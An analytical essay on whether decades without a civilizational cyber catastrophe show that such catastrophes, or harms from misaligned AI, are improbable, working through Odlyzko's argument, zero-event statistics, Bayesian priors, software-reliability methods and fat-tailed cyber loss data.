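# What decades without a civilizational cyber catastrophe show about tail risk

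## The clean record and the argument built on it

A civilizational cyber catastrophe is harm done through computers that destroys or lastingly cripples organised society across many countries. None has occurred. Criminals and intelligence services have been breaking into networked computers for decades, and botched software updates have grounded airlines, but the affected societies have carried on. Some writers take this history as evidence that a catastrophe of this kind is improbable. Some go further and apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. They argue that the worst fears about bad software never came true, so the fear of misaligned AI is probably overstated too.

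Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, stated the puzzle behind this reasoning in a conference abstract, *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010). He wrote that a Martian arriving on Earth would conclude that computer security was in crisis, but would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Citing the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story, he asked why none of the giant disasters that experts had long threatened had taken place, and why the world in general was doing as well as it was. The second question matters because a society could escape every giant disaster and still be ruined by many small ones. Odlyzko saw no sign of that either. He argued that the world economy had done very well over the previous decade, even counting the crash of 2008, which had nothing to do with hackers, and he credited much of that success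 to the same insecure technology.

### Odlyzko's answer

Odlyzko argues that people cannot build secure systems and would refuse to live with them if they could, because they want more flexibility than a formal system allows. In his view, they are protected by what he calls Humanspace, the world of physical objects, governments, lawyers and personal dealings in which every computer sits. In one of his examples, offices everywhere began accepting insecure signatures by fax in the 1980s, while technologists worried about secure digital ones. The practice held up because one forged fax can seldom do serious harm. A forger would also have to subvert the phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that surround it. Attackers also make mistakes. A clever attacker who wants to steal on a large scale has to involve other people, for instance to launder the money, and the more people are involved, the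 more likely it is that one of them does something stupid.

He developed this into an essay, "Cybersecurity is not very important", which the magazine *Ubiquity* published in June 2019. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) excerpts it at length. In the essay, Odlyzko sides with the "bean counters", the accountants and managers who never paid for the ground-up redesign that security experts kept demanding. He doubts that any cyber disaster has hurt a large population nearly as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017, and he notes that most prominent computer failures came from ordinary bugs and operating mistakes rather than attacks. He also adds a third oddity to the two from 2010. For several decades organisations had simple tools that could strengthen security without a redesign, but they mostly didn't use them, and still nothing terrible happened.

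That third oddity deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if organisations chose to leave their defences weak, strong defences cannot explain the absence of disaster. Attackers may have lacked the skill or the desire to do worse, or societies may have recovered quickly. These explanations lead to very different forecasts once the attackers change.

The appeal to the bean counters is weaker, because security budgets are decent evidence about ordinary losses but very poor evidence about the worst ones. A company budgets for the losses it expects to bear itself. A reader signing as GregW made roughly this objection beneath *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), the Schneier on Security post in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended the essay. GregW argued that computer security is a public good and that the public suffers when firms neglect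 it. Firms also don't budget for the collapse of the society they trade in.

The essay's title also overstates Odlyzko's claim. Denning and Odlyzko (2019) discussed the same subject in *An interview with Andrew Odlyzko on cyber security*, published in Communications of the ACM. When Denning asked about a military first strike on a nation's computers, Odlyzko replied that there will surely be a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", because growing reliance on networks makes them more attractive targets. He thinks only sophisticated adversaries with ample resources and time can launch a massive attack, which basically means states and possibly terrorist and criminal organisations. He advises investing in recovery, including backups that are hard to corrupt, spare communication networks and even amateur radio. Restoring a network takes similar work whether a geomagnetic storm or an enemy brought it down.

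Odlyzko even finds some use in badly written code. Intruders seldom get through messy old software without leaving traces, and their own work is messy too. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, escaped from the Iranian facilities, and its coding style helped experts link it to the United States and Israel. Odlyzko rejects the "apocalyptic claims" and the demand for drastic action that comes with them, since a Pearl Harbor would be terrible but the country would survive it.

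### What the record covers

Odlyzko's Cyber Pearl Harbor would therefore not be a civilizational cyber catastrophe. The damage has to last and reach many countries, which rules out a digital Hurricane Maria confined to one territory and a worldwide outage that engineers repair within a week. Such a catastrophe does not have to cause human extinction. On his website, Michael's Notebook, the physicist Michael Nielsen separates existential risks from catastrophic ones that might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and a civilizational catastrophe could be either.

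Plenty of expensive cyberattacks have fallen short of a civilizational catastrophe. Over six weeks in 2017, two malicious programs, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia, did more than $10 billion of economic harm and disrupted critical services around the world. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, judges in *Does digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) that even this damage "was not truly catastrophic". He attributes this to an uneasy balance between attackers, defenders and backup systems that don't depend on computers. Cyberattacks have probably killed people, though. A fuller version of his piece, the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware (criminal software that locks up data for payment) attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and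 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate is uncertain because the victims were already critically ill.

Accidents also belong in the record, since computers can cause harm without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) recounts that nobody caught the mistake until millions of computers had installed it. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, lists 24 events since 1998 that struck many victims at once and cost over $800 million each. These can fairly be called major cyber loss events, but a record with 24 of them can still contain no civilizational catastrophe.

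The clean record is the absence of a civilizational cyber catastrophe from November 1988 to the end of 2026, about 38 years (assuming the rest of 2026 passes without one). The count starts with the Morris worm, a program released that month by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. It copied itself from machine to machine and disabled a sizeable share of the early Internet, showing that one piece of code could strike many organisations at once. It's hard to see how a civilizational cyber catastrophe could happen without that kind of reach.

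Another starting date would be defensible. Odlyzko's Martian would have heard alarms in 1980, but there was far less of a shared network to bring down then. Even in 1988, hardly any hospital or power company depended on the Internet, so the early years offered few opportunities for a catastrophe. The amount of opportunity that a record covers is called exposure, and it can be counted in years, systems or attacks. Thirty-eight calendar years overstate the exposure if most of the dangerous connections are recent.

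### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning from this record to AI has five steps:

1. Software is insecure nearly everywhere, and attackers exploit it constantly.
2. No civilizational cyber catastrophe has followed.
3. So civilizational cyber catastrophes are improbable.
4. Misaligned AI would have to do its harm in a similar world, or else people fear it on similar grounds.
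5. So the fear of misaligned AI is overstated.

Step 1 has strong support. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, observes that even the most critical software remains vulnerable after decades of work on defence, and that attackers find flaws even in systems with mathematical proofs of security. Newer evidence comes from Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, relays Anthropic's count of thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Flaws on that scale make Odlyzko's puzzle harder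 to explain, because the world avoided a civilizational catastrophe despite them. But a model that finds them quickly also makes the coming years less like the past, which bears directly on step 3.

Odlyzko fully accepts the first two steps. His version of step 3 is more about severity than probability. He expects a large cyber disaster, perhaps several, and expects societies to handle them as they handle earthquakes and storms. He never estimates the probability of anything worse. In the introduction to his essay, reposted on the blog barnoldlaw (2019), he claims only that muddling through has been "good enough" and that we can probably go on the same way. Step 3 as written, that civilizational collapse has a low probability, needs further support.

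Steps 4 and 5 come from other people, who reach them by two quite separate routes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the clearest example of the "similar world" route. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse of AI lie outside the model. Their example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training have grown effective against human fraudsters over decades, and they should work, with strengthening, when an AI writes the email. They extend the point to misalignment, arguing that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity will help whether the attacker is a person using an AI or the AI itself. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* reports the same preference for barriers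 in the physical world, such as keeping power plants disconnected from the Internet.

They also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that we don't know whether its true level is zero and that further research could settle the matter. An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting Earth is a speculative risk because it is already on course either to hit or to miss, whereas the risk of nuclear war depends on future events that nobody can know yet. None of this relies on counting years without a catastrophe. The clean record could at most support one part of their case, the claim that ordinary defences hold up under pressure.

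The "similar grounds" route is about the people who issue the warnings. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) compares talk of cyber threats with talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, says that discussion of cyber threats often exaggerates catastrophic warfare and neglects espionage, which is duller and far more common. He sees similar incentives behind talk of AGI, since companies and defence contractors profit from both the hopes and the fears it raises. The comparison is only part of his argument. He also thinks AGI itself is very unlikely, for philosophical reasons about what intelligence is, and he would presumably still think so if a cyberattack had devastated a country.

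So step 4 involves an unstated choice between two arguments. The "similar world" route needs evidence that a misaligned AI would run into the same obstacles that stopped human attackers, while the "similar grounds" route needs evidence that the people warning about AI reason as badly as the people who warned about cyber war. Either claim could be true while the other is false, and showing that a forecaster stands to gain from alarm does not show that the danger is small.

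### How to read a clean record

The statistical ideas here are simple enough to illustrate by asking how safe a driver is if she has gone ten years without an accident. All the figures in this example are invented.

A driver's annual accident rate, written λ, is the number of accidents to expect from her per year. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of *T* years without one is e^(−λT). A careful driver who averages one accident every fifty years (λ = 0.02) has an 82% chance of a decade without one. A reckless driver who averages one every five years (λ = 0.2) has a 14% chance.

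Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. This ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and so how far it should shift belief. An insurer who had thought her equally likely to be careful or reckless should now put the odds at six to one that she is careful. But the ratio depends on the hypotheses compared. Against a middling driver with λ = 0.05, the same ten years give a ratio of only 1.35. A clean decade is therefore evidence against recklessness, but it does little to distinguish good drivers from average ones.

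If one driver would cause a fatal crash every 4,000 years on average and another every 400, the second is ten times as dangerous, yet both will almost certainly get through a decade without killing anyone. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so the insurer learns almost nothing from a decade without a fatal crash about which driver it has. This is the difficulty with tail risk, the chance of outcomes far worse than any in the usual run of events. The cyber record looks more like this case than like the spotless decade, since it contains many smaller incidents but no catastrophe. Whether the smaller incidents are informative about catastrophes depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. The security analyst Dan Geer raised this question about his own profession, asking whether its inferences quietly assume "thin tails", where extreme events are too rare to matter much, when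 security may have fat ones (Geer, 2015).

The formula also requires λ to stay constant. Statisticians call this stationarity, meaning that the process that produced the past record will also produce the future. If our driver sells her hatchback and buys a motorcycle, her ten-year record becomes a much weaker guide to her future risk. Odlyzko's forecast that muddling through will keep working depends on at least rough stationarity. Schneier granted that cybersecurity had been basically okay so far but doubted that stationarity would hold. In the post on Schneier on Security, he worried that "automation, autonomy, and physical agency" would turn computer security from a matter of data into a matter of life and death.

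Finally, the estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The insurer could compare our driver with all drivers, women of her age, or people who commute on the same road, and would get a different premium each time. The choice is much harder for misaligned AI, and even sceptics disagree about it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI at the end of a line of predicted technological apocalypses that includes overpopulation, pollution and nuclear war, none of which has destroyed civilization. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* is just as dismissive of the AI fear, but it treats nuclear war as the one technological danger that really was existential. The disagreement matters because nobody has ever fought a large nuclear war. Its place on Palladium's list shows at most that states have so far avoided starting one,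 not that civilization would survive it.

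## What zero catastrophes in 38 years can rule out

The formula from the driver example also applies to the clean record, under the same assumptions, with λ now the rate of civilizational cyber catastrophes per year. The formula comes from dividing the *T* years of the record into *n* equal slices, each short enough to contain at most one catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe in each slice is λT/n, so the chance of none in any slice is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). With *T* = 38, the result depends only on λ, and high values of λ make 38 years without a catastrophe unlikely.

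### The rule of three

A natural cut-off is the event rate λ at which a clean record of length T would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this shortcut in a medical journal in 1983 as "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", and statisticians now call it the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations can exclude a death rate above about 3%, but cannot exclude lower rates.

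With no catastrophes in 38 years, the upper bound on the rate is 7.9% a year. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a record with none would have been less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 7.9%, and 7.9% is not an estimate of the rate. The bound also depends on the type of interval used. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary two-sided "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero. That interval would put the bound at 9.7% for the same record.

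Analysts also go wrong when they add such bounds together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. Suppose someone divides cyber catastrophes into attacks on power grids, attacks on payment systems and botched software updates. Each kind has gone 38 years without a catastrophe, so each has a bound of 7.9%, and the three bounds sum to 24%. But the three kinds together have also gone 38 years without a catastrophe, so their combined bound is still 7.9%.

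The bigger problem is that rates well below the bound are still dangerous. A rate of 1% a year is only about an eighth of the bound, yet it gives a 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. Lowering the bound to 1% would take a record of 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

| Annual rate | Chance of 38 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in a century |
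|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 15% | 99% |
| 1% | 68% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |

Based on the middle column, the record favours an annual rate of 1% over one of 10% by a likelihood ratio of about 31 to 1. A forecaster who gave those two rates even odds in 1988 should now give the higher one a probability of about 3%. This is evidence against the view, however long someone has held it, that collapse is always a few years away.

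But the record favours an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.4 to 1, so someone who started with even odds between them should now be 58% confident in the lower one. Over a century, a 0.1% annual risk gives a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, while a 1% risk gives a chance of nearly two in three. At constant rates, it would take about 333 years without a catastrophe to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1.

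### How far the answer depends on the prior

People need a prior to turn these ratios into a probability of catastrophe. The prior describes how plausible each rate seemed before they looked at the record. They then use Bayes' theorem to multiply the prior by e^(−38λ) and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

The oldest choice comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated every possible value as equally likely beforehand. If each year is one trial, this leads to his rule of succession: after *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 38 years without a catastrophe, that probability is 39/40, which leaves a 2.5% chance of catastrophe next year. If catastrophes can arrive at any moment, instead of being counted year by year, the result is 1/38, or 2.6%.

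Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that gives consistent answers whether one works with the rate or another measure, such as the average wait between events. For a rate, his prior is proportional to 1/√λ, so it puts more weight on low values than the flat prior does and halves the estimate to 1.3%. With the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that λ is below 7.9%, which matches the rule of three. Jeffreys' prior lowers that bound to 5.1%.

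Neither prior is as neutral as it looks. The flat prior makes a rate between 10% and 20% a hundred times more probable than a rate between 0.1% and 0.2%, because the first interval is a hundred times wider. Someone who doesn't know the rate's order of magnitude might prefer to give each factor of ten the same weight. But when no catastrophe has happened, the probabilities under that prior can't add up to 1 unless one also picks a lowest possible rate, and that choice changes the answer.

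| Prior | Average annual rate after 38 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (Laplace) | 2.6% | 72% |
| Jeffreys | 1.3% | 48% |
| Equal weight per factor of ten, from 1 in 10,000 a year up to 1 a year | 0.5% | 26% |
| Equal weight per factor of ten, from 1 in a million a year up to 1 a year | 0.3% | 13% |

The evidence is identical in every row. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes more generally that supposedly uninformative priors can give conflicting advice when the count is zero. It recommends putting what is known into the prior and says "it is better to be candid than conservative", since bounds that look cautious can backfire when used in a later decision. Safety engineers have the same problem. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* describes a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman that collects 13 ways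 to estimate the frequency of a disaster that has yet to occur, all with some mathematical or statistical motivation.

Anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% a year may well be right, but most of their confidence has to come from something other than the 38-year record, such as Odlyzko's argument that people and physical institutions absorb digital failures. Anyone who puts it at 1% also needs other support, because the record only fails to rule out that rate.

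### What engineers make of failure-free operation

Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly airliners. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is far longer than anyone could test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, with a flat prior, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time *t*. It therefore has an even chance of surviving for another t₀.

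For the clean record, that means a 50% chance of getting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2064 without a catastrophe. This low figure is largely due to the flat prior, and Jeffreys' prior raises it to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini called their flat prior "rather unrealistic", so they also considered an observer with genuine prior beliefs.

They asked what such an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a 46% probability that it would last that long, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points. The arithmetic depends only on the thousand-to-one ratio between the two periods, so it also applies to catastrophes. Anyone who concludes from 38 years without one that the next is probably more than 38,000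 years away must have almost believed that already.

They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such faults can easily stay hidden for decades. This doesn't prove that society has similar hidden weaknesses, but it shows that a system can run smoothly for a long time and still have many of them.

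Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same view using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

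A civilizational cyber catastrophe has to strike many countries together, so there is only one copy of the world in which to observe it. Counting the world's roughly 190 countries separately would turn 38 years into some 7,200 country-years. If no country has yet been lastingly crippled through its computers, the resulting bound is 0.04% a year, but it applies to a single country and assumes that countries fail independently. That assumption is doubtful because countries run much of the same software on the same networks.

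### Giving optimism its due

A flat prior leaves out a possibility that optimists care about, which is that the catastrophe simply can't happen. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build their account of aircraft certification on the equivalent idea that software may contain no dangerous faults. Let *p* be the probability that it has none, and *q* the chance of failure per flight if it does have some. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

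p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays constant. If inspectors can justify a *p* of 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of lasting the whole life of the fleet, however many flights that is.

Thirty-eight years without a civilizational cyber catastrophe are reassuring for someone who already has some reason for optimism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a catastrophe is impossible, and has no idea of the rate if it is possible. For the next 38 years, the worst case is a rate of about 2.3% a year, which is low enough that the world could plausibly have avoided a catastrophe so far, but high enough to be dangerous later. Even then, the chance of another 38 years without one is 83%. The chance of a century without one is at least 72%, whatever the rate. Without the record, the guaranteed minimum would be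 only 50%, because the rate could be arbitrarily high.

The 50% figure may not be reasonable. Inspectors can check the requirements and code of aircraft software against each other, but nobody can do that for a whole civilization. Odlyzko's case for resilience is about the closest available substitute. It supports a very low rate of catastrophe better than a rate of zero, though the two differ little over a single century.

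Conservative Bayesian inference centres on the least favourable assumption. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* because experts can seldom justify a complete prior. An expert may be able to defend only a single statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst answer among all those consistent with that statement.

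Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that a car was as safe as human drivers. A classical analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the figure at 275 million. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident of this would need 476 million.

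By the same calculation, someone who starts out 50% confident that the annual rate is at most 0.1% can claim at least 58% confidence, after 38 clean years, that it is below 1%. If they started at 90%, they can claim 93%. No amount of clean history would let them claim a rate below 0.1%, because they started with no belief about how the probability was distributed below that point. Zhao and colleagues found the same limit for cars.

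Statistical testing works when the target is modest and trials are plentiful. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a safety system that responds correctly to 4,602 representative demands, which is enough for 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. The British nuclear industry obtained this kind of evidence for the Sizewell B reactor by testing its protection software extensively after the reactor was licensed. Engineers could simulate as many emergencies as they needed.

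### Billions of attacks or 38 years?

One objection to the analysis above is that attackers have struck computers billions of times without causing a civilizational catastrophe, so perhaps the sample is in the billions and the rule of three should give a tiny risk.

It does give a minuscule risk per attack. Suppose there are a billion attacks every year. The record then contains 38 billion attacks and no catastrophe, so by the rule of three, at most one attack in about 12.7 billion leads to a catastrophe. With another billion attacks next year, the risk for that year is at most 7.9%, the same annual bound as before. The assumed number of attacks doesn't change this result, because it divides the risk per attack and then multiplies it again to give the risk per year.

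Butler and Finelli's formula shows why. If a program receives *K* inputs per hour and fails on each with probability *p*, its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−Ktp). Only the product of *K* and *p* matters. Counting inputs rather than hours helps when testers can run inputs faster than real life would supply them, which nobody can do for civilization. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system that receives one input a month needs an expected 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second.

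The objection is partly right. The record firmly rules out a world where even one attack in a million could bring down civilization, because billions of attacks would have done so long ago. But a very rare kind of attack could still bring it down even if almost all attacks are harmless, and the record can't exclude that.

The billions of attacks are also far from independent trials. Most are automated scans or fraudulent emails, which could hardly cripple a country even if they succeeded. When a worm reaches a million machines through one flaw, that amounts to a million tests of the same flaw and provides little evidence about any other. If we count only the 24 major cyber loss events as trials, the upper bound on the chance that any one such event becomes a civilizational catastrophe is about 12%.

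Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving car into a series of mistakes. They found situations in which a test with no failures should leave an assessor less confident than a test with a few. If failures cluster, a long stretch without any may be the gap between two clusters, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that they don't cluster. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the worst-case answer. The years without a cyber catastrophe may be correlated too. One lasting condition, such as restraint among the few states able to mount the worst attacks, could explain many of them, and then 38 years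 would contain far fewer than 38 independent tests.

### When exposure grows

The choice of unit matters when exposure changes over time. The 7.9% bound assumes that a year in the 1990s put as much at risk as a year does now. Suppose instead that exposure has grown by 10% a year (a figure invented for illustration) while the risk per unit of exposure has stayed constant. The 38-year record is then equivalent to only about ten years at today's exposure, and the bound on the current annual rate rises from 7.9% to nearly 30%.

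The clean record also supports a shorter forecast. With a flat prior, it still gives even odds of surviving an equal amount of exposure, but the world would get through that amount in about seven years instead of 38. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe the same effect in fleets of self-driving cars. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future driving over which the risk of an accident stays acceptably low. Each safe mile extends the horizon, but a growing fleet extends it less in calendar time because more cars drive those miles sooner.

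Their remedy is to let the fleet grow only as fast as the evidence allows. Rushby and colleagues think airliner certification already works roughly like this. A new type begins with a few aircraft, and six months of safe flying supports flying a larger fleet for the next six. Nobody released the Internet this way. Hospitals, banks and power companies connected when it suited them, without waiting for its safety record to justify expansion.

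A failure-free record in an earlier setting can still raise confidence in safety in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has handled 200 test scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding up to 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the worst-case confidence in its safety from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. This result assumes 90% confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one.

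Growing exposure does not necessarily increase the danger, because defenders also learn. If they had cut the risk per unit of exposure by about 9% a year, that would have offset 10% annual growth in exposure, and the bound of 7.9% would stand. Littlewood and Strigini's data on debugging show how hard it can be to sustain such improvement. In one command and control system, engineers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, and fixed faults as they appeared, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, so later repairs tend to bring smaller improvements. Society can also protect itself against faults that nobody has found yet in ways those engineers could not, such as by keeping paper records or disconnecting a power plant from the network.

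## What the sizes of past cyber losses imply about larger ones

The calculations so far use only whether a catastrophe happened in each year. They leave out the worms, breaches and outages that did happen, and what each one cost. Engineers who build sea walls plan for floods higher than any on record by measuring how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher, then extending the pattern. Insurers and statisticians have tried the same with cyber losses, and their results bear on Geer's question about whether security has thin or fat tails.

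Most studies of past cyber losses find fat tails, probably fatter than those of storms and floods. A modest average loss is therefore poor evidence of safety. Fat tails also make a catastrophe hard to predict, because small changes in the method produce huge changes in the forecast.

### Averages that never settle

The usual model of a fat tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Above some threshold *u*, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

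P(X > x) = (u/x)^α.

The tail exponent α determines how fast large losses become rare. Losses ten times larger are 10^α times rarer, which is 100 times if α is 2, ten times if α is 1, and about three times if α is 0.5. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve of human heights, this factor keeps growing with size, so a height of five metres practically never occurs.

We can see how α affects the average by sorting losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. If α is 1, losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below but a tenth as common, so every band adds the same amount to the average. Since there is no highest band, the average is infinite. If α is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it. In general, the average is αu/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less.

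Real losses are finite, but under a distribution with an infinite mean, the average of past losses does not settle down as more data come in. Occasionally a new record loss raises the average, which looks reassuringly low until that happens. With α at 0.5, the total tends to grow with the square of the number of events, so a list ten times as long will typically have an average about ten times as high.

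Averages are also unreliable when α is slightly above 1. If α is 1.1, the true average is 11 times the threshold, but half of it comes from events more than 1,000 times the threshold. Only about one event in 2,000 is that large, so a list of 24 events has roughly a 1% chance of containing one. Most such lists therefore have an average that is too low, and a few have one that is much too high.

### Measuring the tail

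The first good measurements came from thefts of personal data, because many breaches become public along with the number of people affected. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Among incidents that exposed more than about 70,000 identities, they found a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was much the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed stable while the number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off.

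With an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen identities grows roughly as time to the power 1.4, even if thefts become no more frequent. Doubling the period covered therefore multiplies the total by about 2.6. Maillart and Sornette remark that the Internet will seem more and more dangerous for this reason alone. A sceptic could fairly cite this against people who treat each record breach as proof that security is getting worse.

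For hacking, though, the tail does seem to have become fatter. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, examined 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from 2005 to September 2017. For break-ins by outsiders, the tail exponent fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. At 0.35, a breach ten times as large is only 2.2 times as rare. Accidental disclosures and lost or stolen hardware showed no comparable trend. However, Wheatley and colleagues note that Edwards and co-authors had argued in 2016 that breaches were not becoming heavier-tailed.

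They also found that the largest hacks were smaller than a pure power law would predict. A Pareto distribution with an upper limit fitted better, and so did a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The data could not show which of these two fitted better. The choice hardly affects predictions of next year's breaches, but it greatly affects predictions of something a thousand times larger, because the lognormal, unlike the truncated Pareto, has no upper limit.

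The tail exponent for cost also differs from the one for records, because large breaches cost less per record than small ones. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate that cost grows as breach size to the power 0.76 and another that the power is 0.3. If cost grows as size to the power *s*, the tail exponent for cost is α/s. An exponent of 0.35 for records then becomes 0.46 for cost under the first estimate and about 1.2 under the second. The same breach data could therefore imply either an infinite or a finite average cost, depending on how fast cost grows with breach size.

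*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) avoided this conversion by studying financial losses directly. It used a commercial database from the firm Advisen that covers more than 132,000 incidents between 2008 and 2020, but only 3,792 had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis. Among these, malicious data breaches cost $24.9 million on average, with a median of about $0.5 million. The paper measured the tail with the Hill estimator, which divides each large loss by a threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For most types of incident and most business sectors, the estimates were below 0.5, which implies that the loss distribution has no finite mean.

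A few giant losses also dominated the analysis of what causes cyber losses. When Malavasi and colleagues replaced the dollar amounts with ranks, so that a billion-dollar loss counted as only one place above the next largest, most of the apparent risk factors were no longer statistically significant.

French police data, by contrast, suggest that the expected cyber loss is finite. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) reached this conclusion by analysing complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, which serves rural and outer suburban areas. Nearly 61,000 complaints reported a loss, the largest about €8 million. The victims were mostly individuals and smaller businesses, which have limited amounts to lose. The result is therefore reassuring for their insurers, but it is much weaker evidence about events that strike thousands of large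 organisations together.

For comparison, Dacorogna and colleagues give typical exponents of 1.2 to 2 for windstorms, floods and pandemics, and 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates an index for economic losses that corresponds to an exponent of about 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 5.9. Past losses are a much better guide to future averages when the exponent is that high.

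### Twenty-four events and $356 billion

Most of these studies measure losses one organisation at a time, but a civilizational catastrophe would have to hit many at once. The best public list of multi-victim losses is in *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026). Its 24 major cyber loss events cost about $356 billion in total, in 2025 dollars. The two largest, the SoBig worm of 2003 and the MyDoom worm of 2004, cost about $73 billion each, or 41% of the total together. The median event cost about $5 billion.

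The losses are also concentrated in time, with 82% of the total coming from the fourteen events between 1998 and 2004. NotPetya, which many people remember as the worst cyberattack in history, ranks tenth at $13 billion.

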